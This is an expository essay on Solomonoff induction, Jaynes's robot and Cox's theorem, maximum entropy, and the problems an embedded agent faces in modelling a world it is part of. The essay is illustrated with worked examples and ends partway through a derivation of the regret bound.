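# Solomonoff induction, the universal prior and Jaynes's account of inference: how an agent inside the world could learn an accurate model of it

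## What it takes to learn a model of a world one is part of

Inductive inference is reasoning from observations to conclusions that go beyond them. For example, an astronomer might use a planet's recorded positions to predict its position next year or to infer a law of gravity. In the twentieth century, two Americans developed idealised accounts of how to reason this way. The physicist Edwin Jaynes treated probability theory as an extension of logic and imagined a robot that reasons by it. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, combined probability with the theory of computation to develop Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight.

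Solomonoff induction and Jaynes's account of inference both start with a reasoner that receives a stream of observations and wants an accurate model of whatever produces them. The question is how it can learn such a model, and what changes if it is part of what it is modelling. Every actual reasoner is in that position. A person's brain is made of atoms that obey the physics the person is trying to learn, and a computer that forecasts the weather gives off heat into the air it is modelling.

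### Degrees of belief and Bayes's rule

Jaynes's *Probability Theory* (2003) begins with a policeman who hears a burglar alarm at night and sees a masked man climb out through the broken window of a jewellery shop, carrying a bag of jewellery. The policeman decides at once that the man is dishonest, though this does not follow logically from what he saw. The man might own the shop and have come home from a masquerade without his key, just as a passing truck threw a stone through the glass. But this innocent story is far less plausible than the guilty one. For Jaynes, a probability is a number that measures plausibility, given what the reasoner knows. A probability of 0.9 for rain this morning describes how strongly the available information supports rain, and does not require a long run of identical mornings.

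Rain is Jaynes's own next example. Let the hypothesis be that rain will start by 10 a.m., and the observation be clouds at 9:45. Rain needs clouds, so clouds make rain more plausible without proving it. Some made-up numbers show by how much. Suppose that, before looking at the sky, the reasoner gives rain a probability of 0.2. This is the *prior*. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to what the reasoner then observes: 1 for rain, since rain makes the clouds certain, and, say, 0.25 for a dry morning. Bayes's rule combines the two into a *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis h after the evidence e:

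P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

Here P(e), the probability of clouds whether or not it rains, is 1 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the posterior for rain is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. Very dark clouds would be stronger evidence. If they appear on rainy mornings with probability 0.8 and on dry ones with probability 0.05, the same calculation raises the probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.8. The update depends on the ratio between the likelihoods, so an observation that every hypothesis makes equally probable doesn't change the belief.

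When observations arrive in sequence, the posterior after each one becomes the prior for the next. The reasoner predicts by averaging the forecasts of all its hypotheses, weighted by their current probabilities.

The rule does not specify where the first prior comes from, and the prior affects the conclusion. Jaynes points out that if policemen met such a scene several times a night, and the masked man always turned out to be innocent, they would soon learn to ignore it. A reasoner at the start of its stream has no such experience to draw on, and Solomonoff's proposal for that case depends on an exact definition of a program.

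### Programs, computability and length in bits

In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Alan Turing (1936) supplied that notion by asking what a person can calculate with paper and fixed rules. He described a machine with a finite number of internal states and a tape, which it scans one square at a time. The current state and the scanned symbol determine whether the machine prints or erases, which way it moves, and which state it enters next. The table of these rules is the machine's program. Turing's first example has four states and prints 0, 1, 0, 1 for ever.

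A sequence is *computable* if some machine of this kind can write it out digit by digit. The digits of π are computable, although they never end. Turing also defined a number that no machine can compute, and proved that no general procedure can determine, for every machine, whether it will keep printing digits for ever. The second result limits any learner that consults all programs at once, because some programs will stop producing output and no test can always tell in advance which ones.

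Turing then designed one machine, a *universal computer*, that can imitate any of the others. If its tape begins with a coded description of a machine, it prints whatever that machine would print. An ordinary laptop is a universal computer, apart from its limited memory.

A universal computer makes it possible to measure how much information a single object contains. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, presents this measure as the meeting point of Turing's theory of computation and Claude Shannon's theory of information. The *description length* of a string of symbols, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that prints the string and then halts. A million digits of alternating 0s and 1s have a tiny description length, since "print 01 half a million times" is enough. A million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly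 have a description length of about a million bits, because most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. Strings of n bits outnumber programs shorter than n − 10 bits by more than a thousand to one, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have such a program. Description lengths depend on the programming language, or *reference machine*, but changing the language shifts them by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages.

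A probability can be expressed as a number of bits, and Bédard shows this with a horse race. Eight horses have winning chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for the last four, 1/64 each. Someone has to report the winners of many races in as few bits as possible. The best code gives the favourite a one-bit codeword (0), the second horse two bits (10), the third three (110), the fourth four, and each of the others six. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver always knows where one ends. This code averages two bits per race, while a code with equal lengths would need three. A horse with probability p gets a codeword of log₂(1/p) bits. Solomonoff's universal prior goes the other way, from lengths to probabilities. It gives a program of n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ, which is the chance that n tosses of a fair coin would produce it.

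### Predicting well and describing the causes

Calling a model "accurate" can mean that it predicts observations well or that it correctly describes their hidden causes. A tide table is accurate only in the first sense, because it gives the height of the water at noon tomorrow but contains nothing about the Moon.

Bayes's rule alone ensures a good deal of predictive accuracy. *Embedded World-Models*, an essay by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains why by treating hypotheses as experts and their probabilities as trust. The reasoner's forecast for a sequence of observations is the average of the experts' forecasts, weighted by initial trust. It therefore gives any sequence at least π times the probability given by an expert who started with trust π. If a forecaster's loss is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it gave to what happened,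 the reasoner's loss exceeds that expert's by at most log₂(1/π) bits, however long the sequence runs. For an expert who started with one eighth of the trust, the limit is three bits in total.

None of this requires any of the experts to be right, but other kinds of success do. MIRI warns that if the process generating the data is missing from the list of hypotheses, the posterior can oscillate forever, and estimates of hidden variables and causal structure may be bad even while the bound on prediction holds. The condition that the true process is on the list is called *realizability* or, in game theory, a *grain of truth*.

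This is hardly a concern on the view of decision-making that Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) take in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*. They hold that people like models because models give them a sense of understanding, but that good decisions depend only on predictions.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues show what this view gives up. They trained a small transformer (109 million parameters), the type of neural network behind current chatbots, on ten million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predicted positions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the true ones. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance.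 Five samples of solar systems yielded five different formulas, all of them wrong. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of a single mass, and didn't include distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time. The board game Othello gave a similar result: networks that had learned to predict moves often reconstructed a wrong board on which the same moves were legal as on the true one.

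In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated label, so the network had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used plain numbers instead, on a simpler set of single-planet orbits, and added noise during training to keep errors from piling up. What the network learned then depended on how many past positions it was given. With only the two latest positions, its internal activity encoded the gravitational force almost perfectly. With a hundred, it encoded the force less well but the axes of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly, which suggests it was fitting curves, as Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. The curve-fitting network also predicted better over long stretches,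 because noise affects a fit to a hundred points less than a force worked out from two, so choosing between the networks by these predictions would have favored the one that encoded the force less well.

Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary for a world model but not sufficient. Someone who shares Rathmanner and Hutter's view could reasonably reply that the data were too narrow. A planet that always follows the same ellipse can be predicted without any notion of force. If the data also included falling stones and comets deflected by Jupiter, ellipses would no longer fit, but one short law would cover everything. A preference for short programs would then favour Newton's law on predictive grounds alone.

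The reply works when some possible observation would be more probable under one hypothesis than under the other. If two hypotheses give the same probability to every possible sequence of observations, the ratio between their probabilities never changes from its prior value. The main theorems about Solomonoff induction concern prediction, so they don't help to choose between such hypotheses. Only the prior can favour one of them, and Solomonoff's prior favours the one that takes fewer bits to write down.

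### The player and the robot

So far, this report has treated the reasoner as if it were outside the world it is learning about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how much this simplifies the problem by comparing two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only on the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about his own brain, because it is not in the game. Emmy is a robot inside the world she acts on. She is smaller than that world and made of the same materials, so events in it can damage her or change how she thinks. She can also study and rebuild herself, and her next action is part of the world she is trying to predict.

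Alexei is a *dualistic* agent, one that stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through inputs and outputs. Emmy is an *embedded* agent. Most of the standard theory describes agents like Alexei, including AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, which plans its actions with a version of Solomonoff's prior. As Wyeth and Hutter wrote in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AIXI assumes that no event in the environment can overwrite its policy.

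Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) define embedding formally in *The World Is Bigger!*. One of their example environments is the Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. Patterns in this grid can carry out any computation, so a finite patch can run a program that senses, remembers and acts, and this program is the embedded agent. However large the patch, the grid around it has more capacity. Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that if the cells bordering the agent's memory serve as its input, the agent is mathematically equivalent to an ordinary one that exchanges signals with a partly hidden environment. An embedded agent can therefore still have inputs and outputs. But nothing guarantees that such a border exists or lasts, and Demski and Garrabrant add that a large enough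 world may contain copies of the agent, making it unclear which inputs and outputs are the agent's own.

### The modeller inside the model

Applying Jaynes or Solomonoff to Emmy raises two difficulties. The first is that her model has to include the thing that does the modelling, and as MIRI puts it, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." A model of the world in every detail would include every detail of Emmy, including the model itself, yet it would have to fit into one part of her.

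This is weaker than it looks as an argument about size, because a world can have a short description and a history far too long for anything inside it to work through. The rules of the Game of Life take only a few lines to write down, but no inhabitant of the grid could compute everything that follows from them. MIRI allows that Emmy might know the true physics and the exact starting conditions and still be able to infer only roughly what they imply. Even then, the theory would not apply to her, because Bayes's rule needs the probability that each hypothesis gives to the observations, and she could not always work it out.

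More memory and speed would not solve the rest of the problem. MIRI imagines a cartographer mapping a road that is still under construction, while the builders can see the map and intend to prove it wrong. No map of the finished road can be correct. A predictor whose forecasts affect what it forecasts can have the same problem, and the clearest example is a predictor of its own actions. Solomonoff induction has a further problem because it considers only computable hypotheses but is itself uncomputable, so its hypotheses exclude any world that contains a perfect Solomonoff reasoner. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that if an AIXI agent has a neighbour that also runs AIXI, the agent's true environment lies outside its hypotheses, so its prior lacks the "grain of truth" it would have if it gave that environment some probability.

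The other difficulty is the link between physics and what the agent perceives. A *percept* is one item of an agent's input, such as one frame from Emmy's camera. Alexei doesn't have to work out this link, because a video game produces pictures on a screen and he is looking at the screen. A physical theory of Emmy's world instead gives the state of every particle or cell at each moment. It doesn't identify which part of that world is her camera, or how voltages in the camera become the percepts she reasons from. MIRI describes one proposal in which the agent keeps its knowledge of itself separate from its theory of the universe and joins the two with a "bridging hypothesis". In the same essay, MIRI doubts whether this is the right structure.

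Specifying such a link makes a hypothesis longer, which lowers its weight under Solomonoff's prior. If Emmy's world has about a million places where her camera could be, naming the right one takes about 20 bits, which divides the hypothesis's weight by about a million. A program that printed the camera's frames directly, with no physics in it, would not need those 20 bits, but it would have to encode separately every regularity in the frames that the physics would have produced.

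## Jaynes's reasoning robot, 1946 to 2003

Bayes's rule does not explain where the first prior comes from, or why degrees of belief should follow that rule rather than another. Jaynes worked on both questions for some forty years, and he answers them in *Probability Theory*, published five years after his death, by designing a robot. People give the robot information as propositions, each definitely true or false, and it assigns a degree of plausibility to every proposition they ask about. The robot represents idealised common sense, not the workings of the human brain. Jaynes tells readers who dislike its reasoning that they are free to design a different robot.

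The design has three requirements. First, each degree of plausibility must be a real number, because the robot's brain has to store it as something physical, such as a voltage. Second, the numbers must move in the direction common sense expects, so if new information makes B more plausible and leaves the plausibility of A given B unchanged, "A and B" can't become less plausible. Third, the robot must be consistent. If it can work out an answer in two ways, both must give the same result. It must also use all the relevant evidence it has and assign equal plausibilities whenever its states of knowledge are equivalent.

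### From consistency to the rules of probability

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox showed that requirements like these lead to the ordinary rules of probability. The argument starts with the plausibility that two propositions, A and B, are both true, given background information C. The robot can't work this out from the separate plausibilities of A and B alone. In Jaynes's example, the next person you meet may quite plausibly have blue eyes and quite plausibly have black hair, and it is reasonably plausible that they have both. It is also quite plausible that the person's left eye is blue, and quite plausible that the right eye is brown, but hardly anyone has one blue eye and one brown eye. So the robot must first judge B, then judge A assuming B is true. If these two plausibilities are x and y, the plausibility of A and B together is some function F(x, y) that rises with each of them.

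With three propositions the robot can group the steps in two ways, and consistency requires the same result from both:

F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

Multiplication satisfies this equation. Cox proved that every smooth, increasing solution is multiplication in disguise, meaning that some rescaling w of the plausibilities turns F into a product: w(F(x, y)) = w(x) × w(y). On the new scale certainty is 1 and impossibility can be set to 0. A similar argument about "A" and "not A" shows that some power of the rescaled plausibilities always adds up to 1. Jaynes calls the resulting numbers probabilities, and they obey two rules:

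P(A and B | C) = P(B | C) × P(A | B and C)

P(A | C) + P(not A | C) = 1

*From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) derives Bayes's rule in one more line. "A and B" is the same proposition as "B and A", so the first rule gives two expressions for one probability. Setting them equal and dividing yields Bayes's rule. If the proof holds, a robot that uses real numbers but follows rules that differ in content from these will violate one of the requirements.

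The proof has a gap, however. The two groupings have to agree only for values of x, y and z that occur together in some chain of propositions, and a robot with a short list of propositions meets only finitely many such values. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern used this gap in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999) to construct a counterexample with twelve possibilities. He gave each one a weight, as if to define ordinary probabilities, then shifted a tiny amount δ between two of the three heaviest, but only in judgements that take all three into account. The resulting plausibilities still come from smooth functions of the kind Cox wanted, but no rescaling turns them into probabilities. Grouping 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 one way gives (3 − δ)/19, and grouping them the other way gives 3/19. The robot never meets this contradiction, because no chain of propositions in its small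 world has those three plausibilities in a row.

Jeff Paris had already published a rigorous version of the theorem in 1994. It assumes that the robot's plausibilities come arbitrarily close to every value between 0 and 1, which takes infinitely many propositions. Terenin and Draper (2015) point out in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* that this rules out a problem as simple as rolling two dice. Their repair, which covers the dice, requires that a theory able to handle an event can also handle a repetition of it. Halpern offers another repair in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, in which the robot uses the same function F and the same rule for negation in every problem it might face. Each problem can be finite, as long as the values across all of them leave no gaps. He also corrects himself by acknowledging that Cox's 1946 paper openly assumed that the equation for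 F holds for all values. But he considers that a strong assumption, and finds none of the repaired versions especially natural.

Jaynes wanted a robot for inference in general, not for a single twelve-way puzzle, so the version with one F for all problems seems good enough for his purpose. But it doesn't support the first requirement, that every plausibility be a real number. That requirement makes any two propositions comparable, so the robot must hold that rain in Lima tomorrow is more plausible than a meeting between Beethoven and Berlioz, less plausible, or exactly as plausible. Many people would say they had no view. Jaynes replies that attempts to build a theory from comparisons alone, without numbers, have reached the same results.

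### Where the first probabilities come from

The two rules derive probabilities from other probabilities, so they can't supply the first one. In *How Does the Brain Do Plausible Reasoning?*, Jaynes describes statistical inference as a search for consistent principles for translating raw information into numbers. He argues that many of these principles must remain undiscovered, because human brains perform this translation every day.

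The simplest principle uses symmetry. Suppose the robot knows that exactly one of n propositions is true, and its information gives no reason to prefer any of them. Swapping the labels of any two propositions leaves its state of knowledge unchanged, so by the consistency requirement they must have the same probability. Each proposition therefore gets 1/n. If an urn holds ten balls, of which three are black, the probability of drawing a black one is 3/10. Kevin Van Horn's *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) derives fractions of this kind by an argument similar to Cox's. The fraction depends on what the robot knows about the possible cases. A robot that knew only that the ball would be "black or not black" would assign probability 1/2 to black.

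Symmetry doesn't help to assign probabilities when the information favours some cases over others. Jaynes proposed the principle of *maximum entropy* for such problems in 1957, in "Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics". Entropy is Shannon's measure of uncertainty. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is the sum of each p × log₂(1/p), which is also the average codeword length that the horse-race code achieved. The principle is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the information, because any other would be more definite than the information justifies.

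Jaynes's standard example is a die. Someone has thrown it many times and reports only that the average was 4.5, where a fair die would average 3.5. The robot must assign probabilities to the six faces for the next throw. Many distributions have a mean of 4.5. One gives 4 and 5 a probability of one half each, but it rules out 1, 2, 3 and 6 without any support from the report.

A small adjustment shows what the highest-entropy distribution looks like. Take a sliver of probability ε from face 1 and another ε from face 3, and add 2ε to face 2. Neither the total nor the mean changes. The entropy changes by approximately ε × (log p₁ + log p₃ − 2 log p₂), and at the maximum this must be zero, or the adjustment (or its reverse) would raise the entropy further. It follows that p₂/p₁ = p₃/p₂. The same argument works for any three neighbouring faces, so each probability is a fixed multiple r of the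 one before:

p_k = r^k / (r + r² + r³ + r⁴ + r⁵ + r⁶)

This is the exponential form, usually written with r = e^λ. Setting the mean to 4.5 gives r ≈ 1.449, or λ ≈ 0.371, and the following probabilities:

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

The entropy is about 2.33 bits, compared with 2.58 for a fair die and 1 for the die that shows only 4 and 5. Counting sequences gives another reason to prefer this answer. Of all the sequences of a thousand throws that average 4.5, fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ consist only of 4s and 5s, while more than 2²³⁰⁰ have frequencies close to those in the table.

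The robot may still be wrong about the die. If it knew that cheats usually load dice by weighting the face opposite the 6, it could set up hypotheses about the weight and apply Bayes's rule to them. Jaynes expects such a model to do better than maximum entropy if its extra assumptions are true, and worse if they are false. He uses maximum entropy when the robot has a list of possible outcomes but no model of what produces them.

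In "Prior Probabilities" (1968) Jaynes extended the symmetry argument to continuous quantities. Suppose the robot knows nothing about the size x of an object, not even whether the figures it will receive are in inches or centimetres. Its prior should then keep the same form when the units change. The probability density must therefore be proportional to 1/x, which makes a size between 1 and 10 as probable as one between 10 and 100. Over an unlimited range these probabilities add up to infinity, so the robot has to set bounds on the size or treat the prior as the limit of priors with bounds.

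### Mistaking uncertainty for a property of the world

The 0.347 in the table describes what the robot knows, not a physical feature of the die such as its mass. A second robot that had seen the individual throws would give a different number, and neither robot would be making a mistake. Jaynes used the name *mind projection fallacy* for the error of mistaking one's own thoughts or sensations for things in the outside world. He thought ordinary English encourages this error, because "the room is noisy" reports a speaker's impression but has the same grammar as a statement about the room itself.

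Drawing balls from an urn shows why the distinction matters. An urn contains one red ball and one white ball, and someone draws both, one after the other. Before anyone looks, the probability that the first was red is 1/2. If the robot then learns that the second was red, this probability drops to zero, even though the second draw had no effect on the first. For Jaynes, the probability changes because the robot has learned something, and it can reason from later events to earlier ones as well as the reverse. The change would be hard to explain if the 1/2 were a physical tendency of the urn, because physical causes only act forward in time.

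The fallacy can also stop research too early. A coin obeys Newton's laws, and someone who knew exactly how it left the hand could predict how it would land. A statistician who treats "heads with probability 1/2" as the final truth about coins has no reason to look for those laws, and Jaynes remarks that no amount of fitting random models to coin tosses could have led to their discovery. He made the same charge against common explanations of quantum mechanics, where it is much more contentious, since on many interpretations of the theory some of the uncertainty does belong to the world.

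### Mrs Stewart's telepathy

In a section called *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, Jaynes applies the rules to data that seem to support an extraordinary conclusion. In an experiment that S. G. Soal and Frederick Bateman reported in 1954, Gloria Stewart tried to guess cards she couldn't see, with a one-in-five chance of being right each time. In 37,100 guesses, she would be expected to get about 7,420 right by chance, with a standard deviation of 77. Soal and Bateman reported that she got 9,410 right, or 25.4 per cent, almost 26 standard deviations above chance.

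If only chance was at work, the probability of exactly 9,410 correct guesses is around 10⁻¹³⁹. That figure means little by itself, because with so many guesses every exact total is improbable. Even if Mrs Stewart had a real ability to guess right 25.4 per cent of the time, the probability of exactly 9,410 would be only about 0.005. The ratio between these two likelihoods favours telepathy by a factor of roughly 10¹³⁶. (This is a little generous, since it picks the success rate after seeing the data. Spreading the telepathy hypothesis evenly over all possible success rates would cost it a factor of less than 200.)

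Jaynes put his prior odds for telepathy at about 10⁻¹⁰. With chance as the only alternative, Bayes's rule raises these odds to 10¹²⁶ to one in favour of telepathy. He still didn't believe in it, and he didn't think this was irrational.

The calculation left out every other explanation for the report. The record-keeper could have made systematic mistakes, Mrs Stewart could have used a small mirror, or the experimenters could have dropped her bad days or invented the results. Jaynes calls all these possibilities "deception", whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot initially gives a one-in-a-million probability to some deception that would yield about 25.4 per cent correct answers. Deception then makes the data as probable as telepathy does, so it remains ten thousand times as probable as telepathy. The new probabilities are about 0.9999 for deception,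 0.0001 for telepathy and less than 10⁻¹²⁰ for chance.

At the start, a one-in-a-million hypothesis hardly seemed worth listing, because chance was expected to explain whatever happened. When chance failed to explain the results, nearly all the probability went to that neglected hypothesis. The data made telepathy a million times more probable than before, but further guesses of the same quality would not raise its probability further. More impressive scores would only make it more certain that *something* other than chance was going on. Jaynes adds that later investigators found further evidence of deception in Soal's experiments.

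The robot's disbelief in telepathy depends on deception predicting the same data, and observers can often arrange a test where it doesn't, so the robot need not dismiss every surprising claim. Educated people in the eighteenth century dismissed stories of stones falling from the sky, until a fall at L'Aigle in 1803 left fragments that French scientists could examine. Jaynes and his colleague Larry Bretthorst met similar disbelief when they announced a method for analysing magnetic resonance signals that improved resolution by orders of magnitude. Other researchers suspected them of being charlatans, so they gave away their programs, and doubters could run them on data of their own choosing. The question of what else could have produced a report also arises when people report their own experiences.

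### What the robot has to be given

Jaynes had to think of the mirror for the robot. If he had left deception off its list of hypotheses, the robot would have followed every rule perfectly and still concluded that Mrs Stewart was telepathic. He says that Bayesian methods can start only once a problem has a model, a set of hypotheses and prior probabilities, and that some scientific problems never get that far. Maximum entropy needs less, but someone still has to list the possible outcomes. He also warns that no amount of new data can remove a false premise from a model that nobody questions. Solomonoff's universal prior is an attempt to do without a hand-made list of hypotheses.

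The theory also leaves out the time and computation that the robot's reasoning takes. Two propositions that are true in exactly the same circumstances must have equal probabilities, even if, as Jaynes notes, proving them equivalent takes immense mathematical labour. A machine with limited computing power has to assign its probabilities before it has finished the proof.

The theory also doesn't give the robot a place in the world it reasons about. People supply its evidence as true sentences, so it never has to work out how a patch of light on a sensor relates to a masked man in a jewellery shop. Jaynes justified the use of real numbers by noting that the robot's brain must run on voltages or something similar, but none of the propositions the robot considers has to be about those voltages.

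## Solomonoff's universal prior and its convergence theorem, 1960 to 1978

Jaynes left the listing of hypotheses to people. Solomonoff wanted a list containing every hypothesis a computer can represent, and a rule for weighing them. He had studied physics at the University of Chicago, where he discussed induction with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, and he hoped to improve on Carnap's attempt to base probability on logic. In 1956 he attended the summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011) recounts a conversation he had there with John McCarthy, one of the organisers. McCarthy thought that any mathematical problem could be written as "find an input that makes this machine produce that output". Solomonoff suggested that predicting how a sequence continues, given its beginning, was an exception. McCarthy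 answered that if you saw a machine print the beginning and keep going, you would think that what it printed next was a reasonable prediction.

Many machines can print the same beginning of a sequence and then continue it differently. In a 1960 report, Solomonoff proposed weighing them by program length. If the shortest program that prints a sequence has n bits, the sequence gets probability 2⁻ⁿ.

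This first rule had several faults. Most of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits need a program of about n bits, so the probabilities for each length add up to roughly 1 and the total over all lengths is infinite. Every probability is a power of two, so a forecast of 2/3 is impossible. The rule also counts only the shortest program, so a sequence with a thousand 20-bit programs gets no more probability than a sequence with one. Solomonoff worked around these faults with special factors and limits in 1960, and again in a two-part 1964 paper. He later used a cleaner definition that avoids all of them.

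### Feeding coin tosses to a computer

Solomonoff's *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (written in 1986 and reissued in 2013) describes a computer with three tapes. The computer reads its input tape from left to right and can't go back, and it writes on its output tape from left to right and can't erase. A third tape, of unlimited length, holds its rough work. Tosses of a fair coin determine the input, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x.

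A very small machine of this kind shows how the definition works. It responds to four openings:

- After 01, it copies the rest of its input to the output.
- After 100, it prints 0 for ever.
- After 1010, it prints 0, 1, 0, 1 for ever.
- After 1011, it prints three 0s and then runs for ever without printing anything else.

With any other opening, it runs for ever and prints nothing. Three inputs make its output begin with 00. They are 100, which the coin produces with probability 1/8, and 1011 and 0100, which each have probability 1/16. M(00) is therefore 1/4. The input 1001 also leads to 00, but it only adds an unused bit to 100, so counting it would count the same tosses twice. The general formula is

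M(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all minimal programs p for x

Here |p| is the length of p in bits, and a program is minimal for x if its output begins with x but would not if the program's last bit were removed. No minimal program for x is the beginning of another, so a sequence of coin flips can begin with at most one of them, and the sum can't exceed 1.

To predict, the reasoner compares the observed string x with the same string extended by one more bit b:

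probability that b comes next = M(xb) / M(x)

This is Bayes's rule again. Programs that contradict the data lose their weight, the rest keep theirs, and the predicted probability of b is the share of the remaining weight on programs that print b next.

Suppose the small machine has output only 0s so far. Its first three openings are three hypotheses: a fair coin with prior weight 1/4, "always 0" with 1/8, and "alternate" with 1/16. The opening that stops producing output after three 0s also has weight 1/16. The table shows each opening's share of the remaining weight and the resulting forecasts.

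| 0s seen | Always 0 | Alternate | Fair coin | Three 0s, then silence | Next is 0 | Next is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 57.1% | 0 | 14.3% | 28.6% | 64.3% | 7.1% |
| 4 | 88.9% | 0 | 11.1% | 0 | 94.4% | 5.6% |
| 8 | 99.2% | 0 | 0.8% | 0 | 99.6% | 0.4% |

The fair coin starts with twice the weight of "always 0", but each 0 halves its weight, because a fair coin gives a 0 only half the time. After eight 0s its weight is 1/4 × 1/256 = 1/1024, against 1/8 for "always 0". The sum over programs gives the same figures, since the only minimal programs left are 100, which has three bits, and 01 followed by eight 0s, which has ten.

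Solomonoff's M uses a universal computer in place of this small machine, so the sum includes every program. Some string of r bits makes the universal computer simulate the small machine, so M(x) is at least 2⁻ʳ times the small machine's value for x. Universal computers can also simulate one another, so switching between them changes M by at most a constant factor, though that factor may be large. No program can compute M exactly.

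M counts all programs, but the shortest ones account for much of it. An inequality from Gács and Vitányi implies that if the shortest program for a string has 1,000 bits, M gives the string a probability between 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and roughly 2⁻⁹⁸⁰. All the longer programs together can therefore raise the probability by a factor of up to about 2²⁰.

### The missing probability

In the table's third row, the forecasts for 0 and 1 add up to 71.4 per cent. The other 28.6 per cent goes to the program that never prints a fourth digit. Programs like this make M a *semimeasure*, meaning that M(x0) + M(x1) can be less than M(x), whereas in an ordinary probability distribution the sum always equals M(x).

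Removing the silent program from the list would be easy for the small machine, but doing the same for a universal computer is impossible, because Turing showed that no general method can identify every program that stops printing. Solomonoff preferred to rescale the forecasts at each step so that they add up to 1, as he explains in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*. In the third row, this turns 64.3 and 7.1 per cent into 90 and 10 per cent.

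Gács and Vitányi report that Solomonoff argued about this rescaling for years with the mathematicians Leonid Levin and Robert Solovay. A program can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−|p|) whenever another program p prints x, but the rescaled version can't be approximated from below. Around 1992 Solovay proved that any way of turning M into an ordinary distribution must change the relative probabilities of some continuations by more than any constant factor. Solomonoff responded in 2008 with a bound on the missing probability. According to his summary in *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff*, if a source with a k-bit description generates the data, the probabilities of getting no next digit have an expected sum of at most k ln 2 over the whole sequence. For a 100-bit source the bound is about 69, even over a trillion digits, so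 the missing probability is negligible at nearly all steps.

### Levin's mixture of all hypotheses

The 1964 paper presented four models of induction. Solomonoff warned in the abstract that "Few rigorous results are presented", and he had only informal arguments that most of the models were equivalent. Levin, then a student of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov in Moscow, made the theory rigorous in 1970 and 1971. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents Levin's version.

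Levin's hypotheses are the *lower semicomputable semimeasures*. A semimeasure ν is lower semicomputable if some program, given any x, can produce a sequence of estimates of ν(x) that never decrease and that converge to the true value. The program need not output how close each estimate is. Every computable probability distribution meets this condition, and so does M.

Take a list ν₁, ν₂, ν₃ and so on of all of them, and give each a positive weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Their *mixture* is

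ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + w₃ν₃(x) + …

A universal computer fed with coin tosses produces such a mixture. It first reads a code that specifies which machine to imitate, then passes the remaining tosses to that machine. If the code for machine i has cᵢ bits, the tosses produce it with probability 2^(−cᵢ), and the imitated machine then prints x with probability νᵢ(x). Summing over all machines gives a mixture with weights 2^(−cᵢ). In Levin's framework, the output probabilities of these machines are exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures, so the mixture includes all of them. Mixtures with different computable weights differ from M by at most a constant factor.

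The mixture also covers chance, even though the programs are deterministic. A program can use the rest of its input bits as random numbers, as the small machine does after reading 01, so the hypotheses include models of loaded dice and radioactive decay as well as fixed sequences.

Levin's wider class consists of what all machines produce, including those that may stop printing. A program can list all machines, so the class has a mixture that is itself a member. Solomonoff's 1964 paper also includes a mixture of only the ordinary distributions that a computer can calculate. No program can list exactly those distributions, because it would have to determine which machines keep printing.

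### Domination and the bound on regret

All the main theorems about M rest on one short inequality. None of the terms in the mixture is negative, so the whole sum is at least as large as any single term:

ξ(x) ≥ wᵢνᵢ(x)

This is *domination*, the property that limited the extra loss in the example of MIRI's experts.

The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the successive forecasts, so the log₂(1/p) losses along the sequence add up to −log₂ ξ(x) for the mixture and −log₂ νᵢ(x) for the hypothesis. The difference is the *regret*, the extra loss from using the mixture when one could have used hypothesis i from the start:

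regret = log₂(νᵢ(x) / ξ(x)) ≤ log₂(1 / wᵢ) = −log₂ wᵢ

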